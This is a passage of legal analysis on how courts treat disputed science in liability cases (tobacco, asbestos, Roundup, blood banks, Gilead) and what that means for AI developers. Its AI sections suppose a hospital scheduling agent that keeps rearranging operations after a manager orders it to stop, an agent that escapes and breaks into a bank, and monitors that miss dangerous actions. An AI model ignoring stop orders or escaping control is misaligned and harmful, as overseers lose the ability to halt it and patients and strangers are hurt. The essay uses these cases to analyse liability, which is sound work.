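Smokers' lawyers had argued over unknowable dangers long before the asbestos cases. In *Green v. American Tobacco*, a Florida jury found that smoking Lucky Strikes had helped cause Edwin Green's fatal lung cancer, but that the manufacturer could not have known of the danger before he fell ill in 1956. The federal appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court whether the second finding protected the company under the law of implied warranty, which treats a sale as a promise that the product is fit for use. The Florida court answered in 1963 that it did not, because a seller was liable for breaking that promise even if it could not have discovered the danger.

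In the same year the federal appeals court reached the opposite result under Louisiana law in *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, which also concerned a smoker who had died of cancer. The court upheld the jury's verdict for the manufacturers and held that a manufacturer is liable for foreseeable risks but not for unknowable ones. Despite the earlier ruling against the company in *Green*, the jury at a second trial found for the company, which finally won the case in 1969. In *Borel* and *Anderson*, courts later applied a rule close to the one in *Lartigue*, while *Beshada* briefly revived something like the Florida rule.

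A company that is liable only for foreseeable risks benefits if the science looks unsettled. Large studies published in 1950 found that people with lung cancer were much more likely than others to have smoked heavily. In late 1953 researchers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours on the skin of mice. On 4 January 1954 most of the big cigarette companies responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It said that "there is no agreement among the authorities regarding what the cause is" of lung cancer and that the companies believed their products were not injurious to health. It also promised money for research into the question.

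The tobacco companies could protect themselves by making it seem uncertain whether smoking caused disease, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. While the question seemed open, smokers who sued would struggle to prove general causation, and other smokers could find a reason to keep smoking. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 memo as "Doubt is our product." The companies also set up a research body that paid for real science, but much of it had little to do with whether smoking caused disease.

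The US government sued the companies in 1999 under a federal racketeering statute, accusing them of defrauding smokers. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), and an appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. She found that for about fifty years the companies had privately recognised the link between smoking and disease while publicly disputing it, and that they had also known nicotine was addictive. The evidence included a survey of the research from February 1953, before the Frank Statement, in which Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, called the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming and the evidence on the other side scant.

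Kessler was deciding a fraud case, which required proof that the companies had intended to deceive. A negligence claimant has to prove less, only that the company should have recognised the danger, so the same papers would be more than enough on foreseeability. Without them, a jury would hear two experts argue about what a reasonable scientist could have concluded in 1955. With them, it could read what the company's own scientists did conclude. (One chemist's memo is not necessarily the company's view, of course. Kessler had a great many memos, written over decades.)

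Smokers who sued in the 1960s had almost none of the tobacco industry's internal documents. Thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson leaked in 1994, and settlements with the states in 1998, 44 years after the Frank Statement, required the industry to release millions more. Asbestos claimants waited less, because *Borel* relied on articles that anyone could find in a medical library. In 1977, their lawyers also obtained damaging letters. In one, from 1935, the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan told a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

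Delay can also hurt claimants. In 2024 the Court of Appeal in London dismissed a claim about asbestos in a hospital where Thomas White started work in about 1949. Hester, in *Looking back in time*, notes that no one is left to testify from direct experience about the period's medical knowledge or standards. The judges had to reconstruct both from documents.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

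The asbestos cases are the closest match for AI harms that have already happened, such as harm to chatbot users and victims of cyberattacks. Developers receive complaints about such harm, and under *Feldman* a substantial number of complaints can count as knowledge before any controlled study exists. A catastrophic loss of control has not occurred, so a court could not rely on a count of injuries like the one Selikoff made by X-raying union members' lungs. It would have to rely on laboratory tests, theory and opinion.

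The shipyard survey was weak evidence of safety because it covered men with under ten years in the trade, and the disease usually takes longer to appear. Similarly, a chatbot's clean record over a few months would be weak evidence that it doesn't cause slow harms such as emotional dependence. Asbestos fibres stayed the same, so X-rays of men who began work in the 1920s were good evidence of the risk to those who began in the 1950s, but AI models change every few months, and a finding about one may not hold for the next.

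AI also differs from asbestos because it can cause harm through plans it makes itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it from liability, because it obscures the foreseeability and intent that the usual legal rules depend on. They propose treating the system's observable features, including its safety architecture, as evidence of its makers' choices. *Margereson* offers a simpler answer for some cases, because the company there was liable without having foreseen the particular disease.

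Cigarette makers publicly denied the danger, whereas Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have talked publicly about catastrophe for years. Without waiting decades for a leak, a claimant could therefore show that AI developers had thought about the hazard, but would find it difficult to accuse them of hiding it. Internal documents would matter more as evidence about the developers' precautions. A memo showing that a company knew one of its monitors kept missing dangerous actions could help a claimant as Lederle's letter helped Feldman. Some material of this kind probably exists, since METR reported that unpublished examples had made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

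A company can talk openly about a danger without adequately warning people. Starting in 1964 or 1966, three of the manufacturers in *Borel* printed a caution on their packages that inhaling too much asbestos over long periods "may be harmful", and advised users to avoid breathing the dust. The Fifth Circuit called this advice "black humor" because insulation workers had no way to avoid the dust. The label also did not mention that the illness could kill them. An AI company chief executive's remark about the end of the world conveys how serious the danger is, but it does not tell users which uses are dangerous or what to do about them. No warning to customers would have protected the children in Armley, or would protect a patient whose hospital a criminal attacks with an AI model.

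Courts should also be careful about assuming that doubt over AI risk is manufactured. The cigarette companies paid to spread doubts that their own scientists did not share. No evidence has come to light that AI developers have done the same, and some of the people most alarmed about AI run the companies developing it. Sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make their case in public, where others can answer it. To use the tobacco cases against a developer, a claimant would need evidence that the company privately believed what it disputed in public.

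Experts in the older cases also disagreed more about the danger than about the precautions. The asbestos companies disputed the hazard to insulation workers, and the cigarette companies disputed the cause of lung cancer. But even the shipyard survey recommended ventilation and respirators, and a warning label cost almost nothing. With AI, experts often disagree about whether a safeguard works at all, so a claimant who has shown that the danger was foreseeable may still fail to prove breach.

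The duty to test applies to AI more easily than anything else in these cases. A developer usually has better access to its own model than any outside expert, so it can often settle a question that outsiders are still arguing about. If an available test would have shown that a scheduling agent misranked urgent patients, the developer could hardly rely on the lack of published studies. However, this rule may tempt companies not to look for risks. *Borel* would help a claimant much less where nobody has a reliable test, as with hidden aims in a capable model.

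## Can a minority scientific view make a risk foreseeable?

Scientists eventually agreed that asbestos and cigarettes are harmful, but they still disagree about whether glyphosate, the main ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, causes cancer. Several juries have nonetheless ordered Monsanto to pay Roundup users who developed cancer. These cases raise a question that *Anderson* left open: how many scientists must recognise a danger before a manufacturer counts as able to know of it?

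### The cancer agency and the regulators

In March 2015 a working group at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, voted unanimously to class glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagrees. It called glyphosate a possible carcinogen in 1985, after a study found rare tumours in male mice, but changed its mind in 1991 and has repeatedly concluded since then that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer. Regulators in the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan agree with the EPA.

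IARC and the regulators were partly answering different questions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained in *Edwin Hardeman v. Monsanto Company* (2021) that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances, and does not estimate how much cancer it causes at the doses people encounter. IARC and the EPA also use different evidence. An expert for one claimant testified that IARC relies on published, peer-reviewed studies, while the EPA relies mostly on studies by the companies seeking approval, which test the active ingredient without the other chemicals in the product. These differences don't explain the whole dispute, because the EPA examined studies that IARC had considered and still thought cancer unlikely.

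### *Johnson v. Monsanto*

Dewayne Johnson was a groundskeeper for a California school district. From 2012 he sprayed Monsanto's glyphosate weedkillers, up to 150 gallons in a day, and in 2014 a broken hose soaked him. That October doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. He called Monsanto to ask whether the spray could have caused it, and nobody called him back. In 2018 a jury found that the company had failed to warn him, under both strict liability and negligence, and that its products had a defective design.

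In *Johnson v. Monsanto Co* (2020), the California Court of Appeal upheld the verdict against Monsanto. The jury instruction on strict liability for failure to warn required jurors to find that the risk was "known or knowable" in light of the knowledge "generally accepted in the scientific community" when Monsanto sold the products. The official notes to the instruction distinguish a view held by one body of scientists from the prevailing view. Monsanto relied on this distinction to argue that even if some studies linked glyphosate to lymphoma, they expressed only a minority view and so did not require a warning.

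The court replied that Monsanto focused too much on which side had the majority and ignored the quality of the studies. A manufacturer need not warn of a speculative risk supported only by "a single isolated report", but it must warn of potential risks, meaning those that exist as a possibility. Other scientists had criticised the studies, and the jury was entitled to decide how much that criticism mattered.

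The court also doubted that IARC's view was a minority view, because several of the official documents Monsanto cited said only that the evidence was inconclusive. This reasoning is less convincing, because the judges later acknowledged that there was no evidence any regulator had concluded that glyphosate causes cancer. They called the award of punitive damages "a close one" partly for that reason.

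IARC's classification came after Johnson's diagnosis, so it could not itself have given Monsanto a reason to warn him earlier. The judges pointed to four studies from the late 1990s on whether glyphosate or Roundup damages genes. An expert Monsanto had hired to review them reported a possible effect and recommended more tests. In September 1999 a company toxicologist wrote, "We simply aren't going to do the studies". Monsanto says it eventually did all but one of the tests, but Johnson's expert said it had followed only one of the recommendations. In *Pilliod v. Monsanto*, a 2021 case about a couple who had used Roundup heavily since 1982, the California courts noted that some of IARC's data had been available to Monsanto as early as 1980.

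*Johnson* is a weaker precedent than the size of the verdict suggests. The judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the jury's findings, and they left this part of their opinion unpublished, so lawyers in California generally cannot cite it as authority. They also said little about negligence, because Monsanto argued only that the negligence finding had to be reversed if the strict liability finding was.

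The damages shrank twice:

| Stage | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | $39.3 million | $250 million |
| Trial judge | $39.3 million | $39.3 million |
| Court of Appeal | $10.3 million | $10.3 million |

The Court of Appeal cut Johnson's compensation because of his life expectancy, not because of the scientific dispute. The jury had awarded $33 million for 33 years of future suffering, although Johnson's own lawyer had said he would not live another two years "absent a miracle". The court reduced that award to $4 million and kept the punitive damages equal to the total compensation.

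Johnson also had to prove that the weedkiller had probably caused his own illness, which is harder than proving that the risk was knowable. If exposed people get a disease R times as often as others, the exposure accounts for roughly (R − 1)/R of the cases among them. One of his experts combined six studies and got R = 1.3, which gives about 23%. Another cited a study in which people exposed on more than ten days a year had R = 2.36, which gives about 58%, and Johnson's exposure was even heavier. California law does not require a figure above 50%, but the calculation shows that evidence can be strong enough to require a warning and too weak, on its own, to win compensation.

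### Could one weak study be enough?

Business groups attacked the ruling. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) complained that the court had disregarded *Anderson*, which refers to the "generally recognized and prevailing best" knowledge. CJAC's *Court Rulings on Roundup Show Disregard for Scientific Standards*, from a group that had supported Monsanto in the appeal, accused the courts of relying on "a narrow and isolated report". The critics fear that if a jury may prefer IARC to nearly every regulator, one weak study could make a manufacturer liable. A JD Supra commentary added that, a month earlier, a federal judge had barred California from requiring a label that said glyphosate was "known to cause cancer". The judge considered IARC an outlier and the label misleading.

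Johnson's lawyers responded in *Johnsons Combined Response and Opening Brief* (2020) that IARC had followed its guidelines and the regulators had not. One of their experts, Christopher Portier, had gone through the EPA's draft page by page and told the agency the same thing. The claim also rested on more than one study, as the jury heard about research on mice, cells and people, and about the warning from Monsanto's own consultant.

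The critics are wrong to call this an isolated report, but they have a point about the legal test. If every possible risk requires a warning, the word "prevailing" in *Anderson* has very little effect. The federal ruling is easier to reconcile with *Johnson*, since "known to cause cancer" is a much stronger claim than "may cause cancer".

Courts sometimes treat weaker evidence differently. In an earlier case about talc and ovarian cancer, a California court refused punitive damages because researchers had stopped short of saying that talc caused the disease. IARC had found only "limited" evidence, in both humans and animals, that talc causes cancer. It also called the human evidence on glyphosate "limited", but it found the animal evidence "sufficient", which accounts for much of the difference between the two classifications.

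### *Hardeman* and knowledge in 2012

Edwin Hardeman stopped using Roundup in 2012, three years before IARC's classification, so his jury had to decide what Monsanto could have known by 2012. The Ninth Circuit held that the EPA's 1985 classification, the later studies and the consultant's findings were enough to make the link "knowable". The trial judge had told jurors that three regulators disagreed with IARC, but instructed them to assess the evidence themselves rather than defer to any of the four. Hardeman received about $5.3 million in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, which the judge had cut from $75 million.

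The Ninth Circuit acknowledged more openly than the Californian court that the science was unsettled. It accepted that both sides had credible evidence and that nobody had shown that Monsanto knew Roundup caused cancer. But the evidence did show that the company knew Roundup *might* cause cancer. One of its toxicologists, Donna Farmer, had written that "you cannot say that Roundup is not a carcinogen" because Monsanto had not done the necessary tests on the finished product. On this approach, a risk can be knowable while scientists still disagree about whether it is real.

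### What *Durnell* leaves standing

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court blocked most claims of this kind in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. A Missouri jury had awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, because the label carried no cancer warning. The Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. The federal pesticide statute bars states from adding to federal labelling requirements. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not add one without the agency's permission, so a state jury could not make the company pay for leaving it out. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought Durnell was asking only for what the federal statute already requires, a label with all the necessary warnings.

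The Court ruled on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It did not decide whether the risk was knowable or whether IARC was right, so the reasoning on that point in *Johnson* and *Hardeman* still stands for products that no such statute covers. The Court soon applied the ruling to another pesticide case, sending back a Californian award, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*.

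States may still ban a pesticide outright. McGraw Hill's *Supreme Court Finds FIFRA Preemption for Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2026) notes that the Court did not expressly address claims based on negligence or on defects in design or manufacture. Those claims may be harder to win, though. The Federalist Society records that Durnell's jury rejected his negligence and design claims. An AI developer could rely on *Durnell* only if Congress passed a similar law, under which an agency approved the developer's warnings and stopped it from changing them.

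### The English approach: who knew more?

In the English case of *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were permanently paralysed after minor operations because sterilising fluid had seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers. Nobody then knew that this could happen, so the court held that the hospital was not negligent. Lord Justice Denning warned against judging such cases with hindsight. Under *Roe*, a defendant is not liable for failing to guard against a risk that no one has recognised, but the case doesn't settle whether the same is true when a few people have recognised it.

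In *Stokes v. GKN* (1968), a toolsetter who had worked for years at oily machines died of scrotal cancer. The factory's doctor knew that the oil could cause the disease but had not warned the men or arranged regular examinations, and the judge held the company liable. He said that an employer may follow a general practice with a good record unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to act on it. An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the standard precautions.

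The UK Supreme Court considered these principles in *Baker v. Quantum* (2011), which concerned knitting workers who said noise of 85 to 90 decibels had damaged their hearing. A 1972 government code had recommended a limit of 90 decibels. According to a summary by the UK Supreme Court (2011), the Court of Appeal had held employers with average knowledge liable from January 1988, and three with greater knowledge liable from late 1983.

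The Supreme Court found for the employers by three votes to two and restored the trial judge's decision. The majority thought a reasonable employer could rely on the code. An average employer was therefore not in breach below 90 decibels before 1990, as Cetnik and Keen explain in *Noise-induced hearing loss at Supreme Court*. The Court of Appeal's dates no longer stand, but the principle about extra knowledge does because, according to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, all the justices accepted *Stokes* as the classic statement of an employer's duty.

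Official reassurance thus protected the average English employer more than the EPA's opinion protected Monsanto in *Johnson*. But Monsanto was not an average employer, because it had toxicologists and its consultant's reports. An English judge might well have reached the same result as the Californian court by asking what the company itself knew.

### Warning, redesigning and withholding

How much evidence a claimant needs depends on what the defendant should have done about the risk. Under Californian strict liability, a company must warn of potential risks, while the corresponding negligence instruction refers to facts that make a product "likely to be dangerous". The Hand formula gives another reason to expect warnings early. Suppose a minority of experts expect a product to cause $10 million of harm a year and the majority expect $100,000. A $20,000 warning that would prevent all of the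 harm is worth giving whichever group is right, but a $2 million redesign is worthwhile only if the minority is right. Withdrawing a useful product usually costs even more.

One of Johnson's experts thought that people could use Roundup safely with appropriate warnings and proper equipment. Even warnings have drawbacks, because a cancer label puts customers off and users stop reading labels that mention every conceivable danger. These are good reasons for ignoring a single speculative report, but they would not have justified ignoring the consultant Monsanto had hired.

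The law does not always separate the duty to warn from the duty to redesign so clearly. Johnson also won his design claim, because the jury had to decide only whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California has another test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Under that test, Monsanto could have tried to show that a safer design was infeasible or too expensive, but the court found no sign that Monsanto had asked for a jury instruction on it.

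### When a developer's own staff are in the minority

Suppose a few researchers at an AI company find in tests that its hospital scheduling agent sometimes keeps rearranging operations after a manager tells it to stop. Most of their colleagues, and most outside experts, think the tests are unrealistic. The company sells the agent without mentioning the problem. A hospital manager later tries to stop the agent and fails, and a patient dies because an operation was delayed.

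The company could not rely on *Roe*, because its own employees had recognised the risk. Under *Stokes*, their knowledge might oblige it to do more than its competitors. The doubts of the majority of outside experts would also count for less if those experts had never seen the test results, which are the main evidence. But an employee's belief is not knowledge, and test records that show the agent ignoring instructions would be much stronger evidence than a researcher's hunch.

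Even a fairly small number of recorded failures should be enough to require a warning. The company could tell hospitals what its researchers had seen and advise them to keep a way of cutting off the agent's access. *Borel* suggests that it should also run more realistic tests. It is harder to say whether the company had to delay the sale, because the majority's reasons for doubting the tests would matter much more to that decision, and a jury could reasonably accept them if the agent was otherwise saving lives.

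The hospital can act on a warning. But if an escaped agent breaks into a stranger's bank, a warning to customers may not have protected the stranger, just as it could not have protected the children in Armley. The stranger would then have to argue that the developer should have redesigned the system or kept it off the market, and would need stronger evidence than the hospital patient's family would.

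## Can unsettled science mean that no duty is owed?

In the Roundup cases, juries decided what Monsanto should have concluded from the disputed science. A judge can keep that question from a jury by ruling that the defendant owed the claimant no duty of care. In the 1990s, courts in New Jersey and California reached opposite conclusions about whether to do so in two cases against the same defendant over the same scientific dispute. The California Supreme Court took up a related question in August 2026, in a case about the alleged delay of a safer HIV drug.

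### A substitute test for AIDS

The defendant in the two earlier cases was the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), a nonprofit that inspects blood banks and writes standards for them but collects no blood itself. Its members could in theory ignore its recommendations but rarely did, according to Pollock (1996) in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*. The director of one blood centre testified that the AABB's standards were "basically the Bible" there.

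In December 1982 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, reported a suspected case of AIDS in an infant who had received donated blood. It called an emergency meeting in Atlanta the following month. No test for HIV existed, so some of the agency's scientists proposed a surrogate test, which looks for something else that infected people tend to have. The most promising one detected an antibody that hepatitis B leaves in the blood. According to Pressler (1995), in *Snyder v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*, the scientists presented figures showing that about 90% of gay men with AIDS tested positive, as did nearly all the drug users and Haitians with AIDS, but only 5% of apparently healthy people outside the high-risk groups.

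Kremer (1999), in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks*, sets out the objections to the test. Blood banks would have to throw away a lot of good blood and explain to healthy donors why they had rejected it. People who feared they had AIDS might give blood just to get tested, and since the test missed some infections, the blood supply could become more dangerous. A study in San Francisco then found many positive results in neighbourhoods with a large Chinese population and little AIDS. Still, one doctor who worried about attracting infected donors thought the test might have prevented about 21% of the AIDS cases caused by transfusions.

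The AABB advised against surrogate testing, and no federal agency recommended it. Between five and ten blood banks, mostly around San Francisco, used the hepatitis test anyway. Researchers announced in April 1984 that they had isolated the virus, and the FDA approved the first HIV test in March 1985.

### New Jersey finds a duty

William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984. A New Jersey jury found that the AABB had been negligent in not recommending surrogate testing. It assigned the AABB 30% of the responsibility, which came to $405,000 in damages. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1996.

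Justice Pollock based the duty on the AABB's power over its members and on the danger to patients. By 1984, he reasoned, the AABB knew or should have known that transfusions could spread a disease that killed most people who caught it. He thought its worries about cost and supply should not have distracted it from blood safety. He also denied that the court was punishing the AABB for choosing the wrong side in a scientific debate. In a passage Kremer quotes, he wrote that associations should not escape liability when they "stubbornly reject persuasive evidence, unreasonably prolong the debate" and fail to tell their members about threats to public health.

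The jury had some reason to think that the AABB had done this. Pressler, who wrote the appeal court's opinion a year earlier, noted that the chairman of the AABB's committee on diseases spread by transfusion had privately accepted before the Atlanta meeting that blood could carry AIDS. Nine days after the meeting, the AABB and two other organisations said publicly that this was "still unproven". Snyder also had evidence that the test would have helped him. The donor tested positive for the hepatitis antibody in 1994, and Snyder's experts inferred that he would also have tested positive ten years earlier. The AABB's experts disputed this. Officials at the blood centre testified that they would have used the test if the AABB had recommended it.

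Justice Garibaldi, the only dissenter, thought that ordinary negligence was the wrong standard because the AABB was doing much of the work of a public regulator. She would have given it a qualified immunity and held it liable only if it had failed to act in good faith. A jury would have had to decide whether the AABB honestly believed its advice, and an honest but unreasonable decision would not have made it liable. She warned against hindsight, pointing out that critics of the test had expected it to exclude half a million donors who did not have HIV. The majority replied that no statute had created the AABB, the public could not hold it to account, and its members had a large financial interest in how the industry was regulated.

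### California finds none

N.N.V., whom the courts identified only by his initials, was ten weeks old when he had heart surgery in San Diego in December 1984. He too caught HIV from a transfusion. The trial judge dismissed his claim against the AABB without a trial, and the California Court of Appeal agreed in 1999. He had surgery more than three months after Snyder did, so the results cannot differ because the AABB knew less at the time.

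By statute, everyone in California owes others reasonable care unless there is a good reason for an exception. Since *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), judges have weighed the *Rowland* factors to decide whether to make an exception. Three concern foreseeability: whether the harm was foreseeable, how certain it is that the claimant suffered an injury, and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to that injury. The others concern policy: moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden a duty would place on the defendant, the consequences of that duty for the community, and insurance.

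N.N.V.'s lawyers argued that anyone could have foreseen infection from a transfusion. Presiding Justice Kremer answered that, because they faulted the AABB for failing to recommend three precautions, they instead had to show that people could have foreseen in December 1984 that these precautions would reduce the risk. He borrowed a comparison from an earlier case about a gas water heater. Anyone can foresee that a heater may ignite flammable liquids stored nearby, but not necessarily that raising it off the floor would make a fire less likely.

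Two of the precautions were asking donors directly whether they belonged to a high-risk group and letting relatives and friends donate for a particular patient. N.N.V.'s lawyers had no study from before his surgery showing that either worked better than what blood banks were already doing. The evidence on the third, the surrogate test, was mixed, and Kremer held that with such conflicting predictions its benefit was not reasonably foreseeable.

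He also relied on the lack of consensus in his policy reasoning. He reasoned that nobody can know which answer is right while scientists are still debating, that liability might push an association into rash recommendations, and that researchers might stop helping to write standards for fear of being sued. He concluded that a professional medical association owes no duty when it chooses between competing scientific opinions, if the experts have reached no consensus and nobody shows fraud or bad faith. This is close to the rule Garibaldi had wanted in New Jersey.

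Kremer criticised the New Jersey majority for discussing the danger of infected blood when the dispute was about the test. He had a point, because proof that the hazard was foreseeable did not show that the test was worth using. The AABB had already been acting since January 1983 on the assumption that blood might carry AIDS, for example by asking people at high risk not to donate. But courts normally consider whether a precaution would have worked when they decide breach, and Snyder's jury had heard eight weeks of evidence on that question. The Californian court took the question away from the jury by making it part of duty.

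Justice Amos, who dissented in part, objected that the majority had confused duty with breach. He would have held that the AABB owed patients a duty but had not breached it, because knowledge was still developing in 1984. He feared that, on the majority's reasoning, the AABB would have no duty to recommend even a proper HIV test once one was on sale. That fear is overstated, since the majority's rule applies only while experts lack a consensus. But his approach is simpler to apply as the evidence improves, because the duty stays the same and a court can ask in each case whether the defendant's response was reasonable at the time.

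The majority did not need its ruling on duty to decide the case. It held in the alternative that the AABB had met the standard of care, because none of the national organisations dealing with the problem recommended the three measures. N.N.V.'s evidence on causation was also much weaker than Snyder's. The record contained no evidence that questions or a surrogate test would have excluded the donor, and the San Diego blood bank already let families donate for a patient, whatever the AABB advised.

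Other courts have also disagreed. Kremer cites a New York court that followed the New Jersey ruling in 1997, and a Louisiana court that refused that year to dismiss a claim against the AABB without a trial. In *Doe v. American National Red Cross* (1994), a federal judge in Maryland distinguished between hazard and precaution, as the Californian court later did, but used the distinction to decide breach. The claimants had shown that by January 1984 people generally accepted that blood could transmit AIDS. They had almost no evidence that rejecting surrogate testing was careless, since the Red Cross had to weigh the deaths that infected blood might cause against those that a blood shortage might cause. The judge saw no evidence that blood bankers and regulators were doing anything but "struggling in good faith with issues of unknown dimension". His ruling shows that a court can dismiss a weak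 claim about a disputed precaution without holding that no duty was owed.

### The HIV drug that came late

In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026) wrote for the California Supreme Court on a claim about a product that the defendant had not finished developing. Gilead Sciences makes HIV drugs based on a compound called tenofovir. The first version, TDF, went on sale in 2001. TDF has helped save many lives but can damage the kidneys and bones. Gilead was also working on a second version, TAF, which it hoped would be effective at a lower dose. It compared the two in a 14-day trial of 30 people, 20 of whom took TAF. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won FDA approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

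Patients who said that TDF had injured their kidneys, bones or teeth sued Gilead for negligence. They alleged that Gilead had known TAF was safer and had held it back to protect its sales of TDF, and that without the delay they could have switched as early as 2006. Gilead replied that the small trial had shown no meaningful improvement. The patients claimed only that Gilead should have made a better drug available sooner. They conceded that TDF was not defective and did not argue that Gilead should have withdrawn it.

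Groban doubted that California law allows such a claim, because a negligence claim over a manufacturer's product normally requires a defect. He assumed for the sake of argument that it does, and asked whether the *Rowland* factors justified an exception for drug companies deciding whether and when to develop a safer alternative. Judges must weigh these factors for a whole category of conduct, so he considered drug companies in general and set aside what Gilead's managers had allegedly intended. He found that only one factor favoured the patients, but Justice Evans, the sole dissenter, disagreed with him about all the others.

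| *Rowland* factor | Majority | Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability of harm | Against a duty: early trials cannot establish that a new drug is safer | For a duty: a jury should decide what the company knew |
| Certainty of injury | For a duty: the injuries were physical | Raised no dispute |
| Closeness of connection | Against: trial results, the FDA and doctors all come in between | For: only Gilead could develop the drug |
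| Moral blame | Against: companies delay drugs for many reasons, some of them good | For: the company profited from patients who had no alternative |
| Preventing future harm | Against: a duty could distort research | For: a company with a patent may gain by waiting |
| Burden and consequences | Against: years of trials, at an estimated $100 million for TAF | For: a small cost beside the profits |
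| Insurance | Against: premiums could make medicines dearer | For: no evidence of a problem |

The majority's argument about foreseeability depends on how drug testing works. Phase I trials usually involve 20 to 80 people and check basic safety. Phase II trials use up to several hundred patients and look mainly at short-term effects. Only phase III trials, with hundreds or thousands of patients over one to four years, are likely to reveal rare or slow side effects. About a third of drugs in phase II advance to phase III, and only 25 to 30% of those in phase III advance beyond it. Groban concluded that no company can truly know before phase III that a new drug is safer than an old one, so it cannot reasonably foresee that a delay will hurt people who take the old one.

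The last step is the weakest. A company can foresee a risk without knowing that it will materialise, and in *Hardeman* it was enough that Monsanto knew Roundup *might* cause cancer. After a promising early trial, a drug company can see that there is some chance that stopping will leave patients with avoidable injuries. The majority demanded more partly because the lower court had limited the duty to companies that *know* their new drug is safer. Its argument about the closeness of the connection is stronger. Even if Gilead had pressed on, TAF might have failed its trials, the FDA might have refused it, or a patient's doctor might have preferred TDF, as some doctors still do. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials are eventually approved. (TAF's own chances were probably better than that, since it was a new form of a compound that already worked.)

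### The fear of discouraging research

Drug companies usually test backup drugs alongside their main candidate in case it fails. Groban worried that if good early results for a backup could later be evidence of negligence, companies might stop running those early trials, or hold back a useful drug until they had finished testing every possible alternative. They might also spend money on slightly improving existing drugs instead of looking for treatments for diseases that have none, because a company could be sued only for neglecting the improvements. He thought carmakers might likewise avoid testing a safety feature such as automatic braking if the results could be used to show that they should have introduced it sooner.

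The patients answered that a company would be liable only for unreasonable decisions, and that moving money to a more urgent disease would be reasonable. Groban accepted this in principle but doubted that juries could judge such choices fairly years later, when everyone knows which drug turned out better. He based his predictions mainly on earlier rulings and on arguments from Gilead and its supporters. Evans objected that this was speculation. The same court had rejected a similar prediction in 2017, in a case about drug warnings, and a 2013 study by the research institute RAND found that litigation over medicines had substantial benefits and substantial costs, which it could not compare in numbers. Justice Pashman had feared the opposite effect in *Beshada*, that companies would do too little safety research if ignorance excused them.

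### How far *Gilead* reaches

Six of the seven justices ruled for Gilead, but not all for the same reasons. Chief Justice Guerrero would have held that a negligence claim against a manufacturer over its product always requires proof of a defect. She thought the majority had created uncertainty for other industries by assuming otherwise, even for argument's sake. Justice Kruger, joined by two colleagues, wrote separately to stress that this was only an assumption. A similar claim against a different kind of manufacturer would therefore start at a disadvantage, although the court expressly left such cases undecided.

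Evans argued that the majority had decided a question of fact that belonged to a jury. She questioned how a company could learn anything new about a drug's safety from FDA approval, since the company supplies the data. She added that Californian courts do not excuse people from taking reasonable care because their field is uncertain. For example, psychotherapists must take reasonable care even though they cannot reliably predict which patients will become violent. She also quoted *Kesner v. Superior Court*, a 2016 asbestos case in which the same court noted that the defendants had cited no authority "requiring a scientific consensus to establish foreseeability" when a judge decides duty. That remark makes it harder for a Californian defendant to rely on the 1999 blood-bank ruling whenever experts disagree.

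The scope of the majority's decision is also in some doubt. Its reasons concern drugs in early trials, but Groban stated a broader conclusion, covering decisions about "whether and when to commercialize an allegedly safer alternative drug". Evans read this as protecting even a company that shelves a drug after successful phase III trials. A later court could reasonably confine the ruling to the early stages, because after phase III the argument that the company could not have known would no longer work.

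Under the ruling, patients can still argue that a drug already on the market was negligently designed because a better design was available. Groban wrote that the court did not question juries' ability to resolve ordinary negligence claims involving complex science, such as claims over a product's design or marketing. But he thought juries would do poorly at reconstructing years of research decisions about a drug that had never completed its trials.

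### Which AI claims are similar?

Suppose the company behind the hospital scheduling agent tries a new training method on a small model. In two weeks of tests, the small model wrongly moves urgent patients down the list less often. The company shelves the method and keeps selling the existing agent. A patient later dies because the agent misjudged his case, and his family argues that the company should have developed the safer version sooner.

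This claim resembles the one against Gilead. The method might not have worked on a larger model, and the hospital might not have bought the new version. A judge might also worry that developers would stop testing new safety methods if the results could be used against them. But the developer would have a weaker case than Gilead did, because no law required it to spend years on trials or wait for a regulator's approval. If it could have tried the method on the full-sized model in a few weeks, it could hardly say that it had no way to find out whether the method worked.

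The family would have a stronger claim if it argued that the agent the hospital bought was badly designed because it could downgrade an urgent case without a doctor's approval. *Gilead* does not protect the company against that claim. The shelved method could still be evidence that a safer design was possible, if the company could have had it ready in time.

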